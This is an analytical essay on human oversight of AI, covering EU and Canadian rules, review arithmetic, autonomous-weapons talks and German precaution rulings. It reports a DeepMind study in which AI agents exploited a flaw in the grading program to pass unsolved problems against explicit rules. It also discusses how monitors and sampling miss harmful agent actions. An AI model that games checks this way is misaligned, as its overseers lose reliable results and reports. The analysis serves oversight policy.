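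The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department cannot escape it by having an official sign the result. At level IV, staff need recurring training, and the department must be able to verify that they completed it. However, the directive does not bind private companies, and a training record cannot show whether an official thought about a particular case.

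Article 14 requires that somebody can step in, while the Canadian rule requires somebody to decide. Both assume that a person improves the result.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by pooling more than 100 experiments. It measured results in standard deviations, so very different tasks can be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

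Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers by late October. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result for people with AI would beat only about 36% of the results that the better of the two achieves alone.

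The newer figure needs some caution. It rests on 171 comparisons out of 1,955, because few experiments also tested the AI on its own. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A sample of that size has about a one in five chance of missing a fault that affects one paper in twenty. The experiments also cover every kind of joint work, not only oversight. In some, people and AI divided the task, and those combinations tended to do better.

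A little algebra shows how an overseer can lower accuracy. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. She improves accuracy only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its human overseer overturns 2% of its correct outputs, she must correct more than 18% of its errors to improve accuracy. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases and she still overturns 2% of its correct outputs, she reduces accuracy even if she corrects every error. In 10,000 cases, she would correct 100 errors and introduce 198. An overseer who once improved accuracy can therefore start to reduce it as the system improves, even if she is no worse at her job.

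The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful override, the same overseer needs to catch only about 2% of the errors to be worth having. A doctor who reviews scans that a program has passed as healthy is in roughly this position, since a second test does far less harm than a missed tumour.

Checking accuracy is only part of an overseer's task, because Article 14 is also meant to protect fundamental rights. In hiring, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an overseer would have to apply EU discrimination law even if the program met its maker's statistical standard of fairness. That law depends heavily on context and on how judges see a case, so people may disagree about the right decision, which makes it hard to establish whether an overseer relied too much on the program.

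### Overseers and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers correct discrimination. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would make a good worker or borrower. One version took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version ignored both.

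In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose between applicants in twelve pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory one. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

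The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The warning did not prevent these effects, which is discouraging because the law relies partly on overseers remaining aware of a risk.

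Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People can distrust a machine in general and still absorb its biases, and they can override a fair recommendation because of their own biases. Article 14 names over-reliance as a danger but does not mention unjustified overrides.

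The payment scheme may have made the results look worse, because it rewarded performance and did not penalize discrimination, whereas a real employer can be sued for it. But in follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The interviews involved only thirteen people, all volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how overseers behave at work. The European Commission (2025), which had proposed the oversight duty, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

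### Green's objection to oversight laws

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks laws requiring oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), relying on Green's research, lists similar rules outside Europe and Canada, in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

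Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who failed to catch it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

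The objection to relying on an untested overseer is sound, and the Joint Research Centre's results support it, but a poor overseer may sometimes be better than none. Even an inattentive reviewer might have noticed how often Michigan's computer system wrongly accused people of fraud. Testing in advance, as Green proposes, would probably have caught the problem too, before the state seized anyone's wages. Such testing is less helpful against faults that appear only after a system changes or handles unfamiliar cases, so an agency would have to repeat it.

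### Twenty-seven minutes without a human

A Google DeepMind study published in September 2026 shows how little time an overseer may have. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the researchers set up something like a mathematics conference for 100 AI agents. The agents had 71 problems to solve and could use a public message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it. A program graded the proofs.

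In the first 57 minutes the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the other 34. Nine agents cheated readily, and five more joined in after first refusing. Sixty-two never noticed, and the remaining 24 objected by warning other agents, refusing to continue or reporting the flaw to the organisers. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody monitored the reporting channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

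This is weak evidence that people cannot oversee such a group, because nobody was trying to. Someone reading the channel could plausibly have paused the run, since some of the reports explained the flaw and proposed a repair. But that person would have had to decide within minutes whether a complaint was right. Someone who checked the channel once an hour might have found every problem already closed.

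The share of agents that cheated may not be typical either, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted an accepted proof first, so honest agents lost their chances while they worked. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the researchers mainly recommend giving agents attractive channels that people monitor, because agents without any tend to build their own. The complaints show that such channels can carry useful warnings, if somebody reads them in time.

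### The arithmetic of review

People could try to avoid late discovery by checking every important action before it takes effect. If a company runs 30,000 agents, roughly as many as Anthropic had running at once on its busiest platform in August, and each takes one important action per hour, checking them at three minutes each would take 90,000 minutes of work every hour. That would occupy 1,500 people without a pause. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40, the company would need 6,300 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or illness.

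Three minutes may also be too little time for a proper check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the process as it runs. If each check took half an hour, the company would need 15,000 people checking at once.

Checking a random sample takes far less work. The table assumes that 30 of the 30,000 hourly actions are harmful and that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

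| Share of actions checked | People checking at once | Harmful actions found per hour | Harmful actions missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 150 | 3 | 27 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.3 | 29.7 |

Reviewing a 1% sample of actions works well for finding common faults. If an update made 5% of all actions harmful, reviewers would expect to find about fifteen harmful actions in the first hour and would almost certainly see at least one. But sampling is a poor way to stop a rare disaster, because any particular action has a 99% chance of going unchecked. If a single agent took one harmful action every hour, there would be a 79% chance that reviewers had seen none of them after a full day.

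Sampling can also miss harm that no single action reveals. Suppose a company has fifty AI purchasing agents, each allowed to spend up to 10,000 euros per order. They all notice that the same part is running low, and each orders 9,000 euros' worth. A reviewer who looked at any one order would approve it, but the company has spent 450,000 euros on far more parts than it needs. Even checking every order would not reveal the problem unless reviewers also compared the orders with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

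### Alternatives to checking every action

One alternative is to check only the actions that could do serious harm. If these are 2% of the total, there are 600 an hour, and 30 people can check them all. This keeps human checking where it is most valuable, because a missed error there does much more harm than a mistaken override. But it is difficult to identify the right 2%. If the program that sorts the actions fails to flag one serious action in twenty, 30 an hour will go through unchecked.

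*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that write software. Its test cases include requirements that an agent left out and substitutions that change what a program does. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because there is no action to flag. Stakes can also be hard to judge in advance, as in the DeepMind run, where the first false proof would have looked like another solved problem.

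AI monitors can check every action. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. Each hour it would flag about 28 of the 30 harmful actions along with 300 harmless ones, which 16 or 17 people could review. They would see about 95 times as many harmful actions as they would in a 1% sample, which takes roughly as many people to review. But only one in twelve flagged actions would be harmful, and reviewers who keep finding nothing may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

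A monitor may also share the blind spots of the agents it watches. Vaccaro and colleagues used a second AI from a different family to check the first in their own research, and they warn that different models can still make the same errors. The people in charge therefore need to test the monitor with planted violations and check some of the actions it did not flag. Under this arrangement, people keep the power to stop the agents and a role in checking, though they mostly check the monitor.

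A company could instead make its agents slower. With 100 people spending three minutes on each check, it could allow 2,000 consequential actions an hour, or one every fifteen hours for each of its 30,000 agents. That would make many of the agents pointless. A milder option is to delay only actions that can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail once an agent has done something irreversible, so it is more useful to delay such an action than to try to stop or reverse it later. If the DeepMind organisers had held each accepted proof for an hour before adding it to the library, the exploit would probably have spread more slowly, although agents could still have described it in messages.

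Slowing the system preserves people's ability to check and stop it more fully than the other alternatives do, and it leaves them time to do some of the work themselves and so keep their skills. It is also the hardest alternative to sustain under competition, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using. However, a delay matters little in a benefits office where claims already take weeks.

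People could also stop judging individual actions and keep authority over aims. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person or company and writing the limits of its authority into legal instruments that software can apply before each act. The responsible person could withdraw that authority. For the fifty purchasing agents, a shared limit of 50,000 euros for any one part would have stopped the sixth order, whatever each agent was allowed to spend alone. This approach copes best with scale because people don't have to write more limits as the number of actions grows.

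This preserves the roles of setting aims and stopping, but leaves most of the checking to software. A written limit, however, blocks only what its author thought of. The DeepMind agents had a clear rule against cheating, but only the grading program enforced it. A manager who never looks at individual actions may also not learn which limits have failed until the damage is large. She would need to sample some actions, or have somebody read complaints from the agents, to keep her rules relevant to what the agents are doing.

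Article 14 allows all these methods because it requires effective oversight without prescribing how many actions a person must examine. Canada's rule is much less flexible at levels III and IV. If a department has 100 officials and each needs an hour to consider a case, it cannot make more than 100 decisions an hour, however fast its software is. This limit holds only if the officials really consider each case, since otherwise the department can issue decisions as fast as they can sign them.

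## Autonomous weapons: the dignity argument and the Geneva talks

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so its human oversight requirement does not cover autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews explains that the person who activates it may not know what it will hit, when or where. Observers disagree about whether any army already uses fully autonomous weapons to kill. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of it. In The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a campaigner points to press reports of early use in Ukraine.

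### Heyns's argument

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's rapporteur on unlawful killings, made the best-known moral case against autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He granted for the sake of argument that machines might one day obey the law of war and even save lives overall. He still thought it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In his view, a person must make that decision and take responsibility for each death, which a machine can't do. He asked states to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

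His argument depends on the factual premise that nobody weighs the life of the particular person an autonomous weapon kills. It also depends on the moral premise that killing someone on purpose without weighing her life treats her as a mere object. Justifying a ban on weapons that save lives requires a further premise, that no number of lives saved makes up for this wrong.

### Shells, mines and a man holding up his trousers

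The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubts that these weapons threaten dignity in a way that other weapons do not. An artillery shell doesn't deliberate either, and the officer who orders the barrage usually knows nothing about the men in the targeted trench. If their deaths are compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why they would not be when software chooses the target.

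One difference between artillery and autonomous weapons is how much the officer decides. An officer who orders artillery fire has chosen a particular trench at a particular hour, and a superior can ask him why. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has also thought about killing, but he may have chosen only a description, such as "armed man", and left the machine to find people who fit it, without considering the particular target it hits.

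This reply does not work for mines, because a soldier who lays one can't know who will step on it. A defender of Heyns can say anti-personnel mines are wrong for the same reason, and most states have banned them. But the 1997 treaty was mainly a response to mines that kept maiming civilians long after wars had ended, and armies may still lay mines against vehicles. So the ban is weak evidence that states accept Heyns's moral premise.

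Having a human fire the weapon does not guarantee deliberation either. A soldier who fires at a muzzle flash has half a second to think. The moral premise also demands more than the law of war, which lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier who is asleep. The law forbids him to attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, but it does not require him to consider what an able-bodied enemy's life is worth.

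A weaker premise would require only that a person has the chance to deliberate, and Heyns did write of deliberation where feasible. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a half-dressed enemy soldier in his sights, running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man looked to him like a fellow creature and not a fascist. The man was a lawful target, so an autonomous weapon that obeyed the law perfectly could have killed him.

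The story shows what people would lose if machines did the shooting, but it does not show that the man had a right to be spared. Few would say that Orwell would have violated the man's dignity by firing. Soldiers who are free to show mercy can also be cruel, and some have murdered prisoners out of fear or revenge. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave more humanely than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger.

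### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose crews who choose every target themselves kill 20 civilians in 100 strikes, and an autonomous weapon would kill 12. If nothing can outweigh dignity, the army has to forgo the weapon and accept eight more civilian deaths.

The German ruling on hijacked aircraft accepted a loss of this kind, but it supports Heyns's argument less than it seems to, because it covers only operations outside war and lets the state weigh the lives of attackers. An enemy soldier resembles the attackers more than the passengers, although a conscript has chosen far less than a hijacker. Civilians are more like the passengers, but the law of war already forbids attacking them on purpose. A civilian who might be killed by mistake has a strong interest in the use of whichever weapon makes fewer mistakes, whether a person or a machine picks the target.

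Opponents of the weapons can dispute the figures. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the American broadcaster NPR that the machines don't understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". A weapon that is safer per strike may also make strikes easier to order. If an army goes from 100 strikes to 200, then at 12 deaths per 100 strikes it kills 24 civilians, up from 20. These are good reasons for caution, but they would no longer apply if the weapon proved reliable and armies didn't use it more often, whereas the dignity argument is supposed to hold even then.

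Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, finds the appeal to dignity emotionally powerful but advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone (*Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, 2019). Concerns about accountability can support much of the same case. If a commander launches a weapon in good faith and it kills a wedding party for reasons nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to convict. The law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, and ThePrint reports that some delegations in Geneva want new rules to close the resulting gap.

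This argument needs no theory of human worth, but it only supports measures weaker than a ban. A state could hold commanders responsible for whatever a weapon does in the area they assign to it, as some legal systems hold owners responsible for a dangerous dog. It would be unjust to imprison a commander for a fault in the weapon that they couldn't have discovered, but the state could still pay compensation and dismiss officers who used the weapon carelessly.

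If a weapon is accurate and someone is accountable for its use, Heyns's only remaining objection is that nobody should be killed for matching a description. This objection is most persuasive outside war. Police may generally kill only as a last resort against someone who poses an immediate threat, so the law already requires them to judge the individual. In war, the objection is a much stronger reason to limit machines that target people than to ban machines that shoot down missiles.

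### A drone that loses its radio link

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase with no agreed definition. An example makes it easier to see what the phrase could require. An officer sends a drone to destroy tanks, and the enemy jams the drone's radio link soon after launch. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has two hours of battery left.

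Without limits, the drone could attack anything within 200 kilometres, an area larger than Bulgaria, and the officer couldn't know what is there. If its software confines it to a square five kilometres on each side, she can study that area before launch. But her knowledge quickly goes out of date. A bus at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in ten minutes, so it could enter the square from well outside and reach the far edge. If the drone must stop searching two minutes after it loses the link, the bus can get at most two kilometres into the square before the search ends.

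The officer also has to limit what the drone may attack. A tank is military wherever it is, but a pickup truck is a target only if fighters are using it, which software can't easily tell from the air. An earlier report by the government experts in Geneva listed limits on target types, duration and area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The power to abort is the hardest to keep, because an order to stop can't reach a drone that has lost its link. The army could program the drone to break off unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. That would preserve the officer's control, but the enemy could then defeat every drone with a jammer, and resistance to jamming is one reason armies want autonomy.

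A compromise is to let a drone finish an attack on a tank that the operator has already chosen, but not look for another. The semi-autonomous drones used in Ukraine work roughly this way, with AI taking over for the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). If the tank's crew climb out to surrender in the last few seconds, nobody can stop the drone, just as nobody could stop a shell in flight.

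### The Red Cross, the Pentagon and Anthropic

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. In August the ICRC (2026) proposed to prohibit those designed or used to target people directly, and to allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. It also wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably. Qubit reports that Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, said she did not want to ban every autonomous weapon but that machines targeting people would cross a moral line.

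Under this proposal the officer's drone could attack a tank but not the infantry beside it. The tank's crew would die without anyone having weighed their lives individually, so Heyns's argument alone does not explain why the proposal allows one attack and not the other. One could answer that the machine at least never sorts people into those who live and those who die. A better, practical reason is that a tank is hard to mistake for anything else, while a man carrying something long may be a farmer with a tool, and a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender.

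The United States says existing law already governs these weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no category of weapon and does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement if the military need is urgent. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator. The officer's drone could therefore be limited to the same two minutes and the same square as under a strict treaty. But the commander would choose those limits, and the directive would not stop her from targeting people.

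The Pentagon's rules also mattered in a dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted the company to allow any lawful use of its models, but the company refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive objected to the weapons because current AI was not reliable enough, not on grounds of dignity, and wrote that they might one day prove critical for national defence. Better engineering could remove his objection, but Heyns's dignity objection would remain. After the statement, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

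### What the government experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

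The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The elements describe which weapons they cover, confirm that the law of war applies to them, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance. They also include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had defined such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the definition, because everything else in the text depends on it.

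The experts reached consensus partly by removing what some states opposed. On the last day, Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, citing the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, lists deletions, including references to design and development and to whether people can predict, explain and trace what a weapon does. The reference to ethics disappeared too. France told the preparatory meeting that the text still lacks limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters. The French Constitutional Council had required an authority to check an algorithm's changes to itself before the algorithm decides about a benefit claim.

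The text kept human control, but as a means of complying with the law of war, which is a weaker basis than dignity. If a machine complied better without a person than with one, a government could argue that the person was no longer necessary, though on Heyns's view a person still would be. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate had already read the requirement narrowly, saying that it set no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control.

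| | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What can outweigh or lift the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross proposal | States that join the treaty | Autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably; use of the others against anything not military by nature | Nothing, even if the weapon is more accurate than soldiers |
| US directive, 2023 version | The US military | Autonomous weapons that leave too little room for human judgement or lack the necessary approval | Urgent military need can lift the approval requirement |
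| Experts' elements of September 2026 | Nobody beyond existing law | Weapons that no one can use in line with the law of war | The law of war already weighs unintended civilian harm against military advantage |

### The November conference

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A state can want talks without having decided what the talks should produce, but heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports in its headline that 163 states want a ban. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries that supported a treaty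 during the conference itself.

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several incompatible plans before it. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and the conference chair proposed two years. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

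Russia stopped the conference on its first day by refusing to accept the agenda. It objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and demanded that they speak only at the end. No other state backed this demand, according to IBTimes UK, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the agenda.

The delegates reached a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that the mandate tells states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, conference president Julien Thöni explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether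 the instrument should become a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Russia, the United States and Israel did most to block a binding mandate, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. Reports conflict about France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both among the opponents of a binding law, but the German foreign ministry told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and would not rule out another mandate. The final text is close to what France, Germany and Britain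 had suggested.

### How consensus shaped the result

Much the same thing had happened at the previous review conference five years earlier, when Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). It counted 40 countries in favour of new law at the time. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported. This growth could have changed the outcome in a body that votes, but under consensus the wording depends on the most reluctant party, which even 127 supporters can't overrule.

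The reluctant states still had a reason to accept some mandate, because if the conference had failed completely, supporters could have taken the talks to the General Assembly, where the October vote had shown that few states would oppose them. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. This may explain why the opponents accepted a two-year deadline but not a promise of binding rules. The mandate also keeps their veto, because the experts must reach consensus again in 2028.

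Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could include the Red Cross bans, and perhaps the reference to ethics that the experts dropped. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against leaving the convention, because the convention's members include states with very different security interests and technical capabilities. A separate treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so if Russia and the United States stayed out, their officers could still launch the drone in the example under whatever limits their own governments chose.

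## Reactor, collider and climate rulings: must a state act against a technology before it does harm?

Most legal limits on machines apply when somebody uses one on a person, for instance to refuse a loan or attack a soldier. A company whose AI builds a better AI has not yet done anything to anyone, and if the new AI gets out of control, a court may be unable to help afterwards. A constitution could still apply to such development if it obliges the state to act against a dangerous technology before it does harm. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered that duty in cases about a nuclear reactor, a particle collider and the climate.

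### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Such a reactor turns uranium into plutonium, which can be used as fuel but also in nuclear weapons. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court that heard his appeal thought parliament should have set more precise rules for something so dangerous, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

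In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It held that parliament must take the essential decisions itself, especially where basic rights are at stake, and that whether to allow nuclear power is one of them. Parliament had done so by passing the Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. The Act did not have to set technical limits, because fixed limits would soon be out of date and a standard tied to current science requires the authorities to tighten safety as knowledge grows.

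The Court also accepted a residual risk. Authorities may license a reactor even if nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but the worse the accident would be, the less likely it must be. According to Rybski, this idea has been controversial, but the Court has applied it consistently. Germany's Federal Administrative Court, in its *Judgment of 21 January 2021*, held that even a deliberate plane crash may count as a residual risk for storage areas at a decommissioned nuclear plant.

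The constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine its decision if unforeseen developments call it into question, and all state bodies must try to recognise dangers in time. The Court left it to politicians to judge whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, and politicians eventually stopped this one. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished the plant in 1985 but could not get an operating licence because the party governing the state wanted to give up nuclear power. The project ended in 1991.

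### The collider and the standard for showing a danger

A German woman living in Zurich asked the Court to protect her from the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together. She feared that it would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. The collider belongs to CERN, an international research organisation of which Germany is a member. She wanted the German government to press CERN to use no more energy than older colliders until experiments had disproved the danger.

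Most physicists ruled the danger out. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, and argued that even a stable one would do no harm, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere. Very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up the complaint, but it applied a strict standard to the state. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A disaster of apocalyptic size must be practically excluded according to current science and technology. If scientists discuss, or at least cannot fully exclude, an intelligible way for such a disaster to happen, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any part it plays in the dangerous activity itself.

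This standard would be hard to replace with a number. Suppose society accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. To keep the average number of deaths the same, the acceptable chance of killing all eight billion people would be about one in eight trillion. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the Court looks at what experts can explain and exclude.

*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the woman lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. A complainant must describe a mechanism that others can test independently, and must answer the known counterarguments at a professional level. The woman relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or properly worked out. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from this requirement, because otherwise anybody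 could stop a research project by inventing a catastrophe. The Court distinguished Kalkar because everyone there accepted that radioactivity kills and disputed only whether engineers could contain it.

This standard favours warnings from an established field of research. If only a few outsiders had noticed a real danger, they would probably lose their case. The Court accepted this drawback because judges cannot settle scientific disputes themselves.

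### The climate order and freedom after 2030

The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, but it set no amounts for later years. Several groups challenged it, including minors and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal.

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the claim that parliament had failed to protect life and health. The state must protect people against climate change, and it must seek international cooperation because no country can stop the warming alone. But parliament chooses the means, and it breaches its protective duty only if it does nothing, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall well short of the goal. A policy that never aimed at climate neutrality would have been plainly unsuitable, but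 the Federal Climate Change Act did aim at it.

The complainants in Germany won on a different ground, their future freedom. Article 20a of the constitution, which protects the natural foundations of life, obliges the state to work towards climate neutrality. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the atmosphere, so the country has a limited emissions budget. Suppose the budget is 100 units. If the law lets people emit 85 by 2030, the remaining 15 will last about two years at 7 units a year. If people emit only 60 by then, the remaining 40 will last almost six years at the same rate, which leaves more time to replace boilers and cars.

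Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so a sudden stop would restrict nearly every freedom. According to the Court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), parliament should have taken precautions against such restrictions when it passed the Act. The Court left the Act in force but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the later years. Parliament acted within months and raised the 2030 target to 65%.

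Some of the complainants claimed a right to a future consistent with human dignity. The Court did not decide how far the constitution protects such a right, because parliament would not have violated it in any case. Other rights already require protection against environmental catastrophe, but the Court thought a related right to minimum ecological standards might add something, because protective measures could one day keep people alive and their homes standing but leave them no meaningful social, cultural or political life.

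### What the law already asks of AI developers

A court that reviews a protective duty first looks at what lawmakers have already done. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, ten times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

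The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Companies can follow a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must always assess, and it tells them to consider whether a model can automate AI research. The company makes the first decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

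These duties mainly apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble suggests that a model used only inside a company can also be exempt if that use affects nobody's rights and is not essential to a product or service for others. The exemption's limits are debatable, since the code calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life. But a model used for months inside a laboratory to design its successor is at best a borderline case under the Act.

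The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a separate convention on AI. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of AI systems. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind them to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

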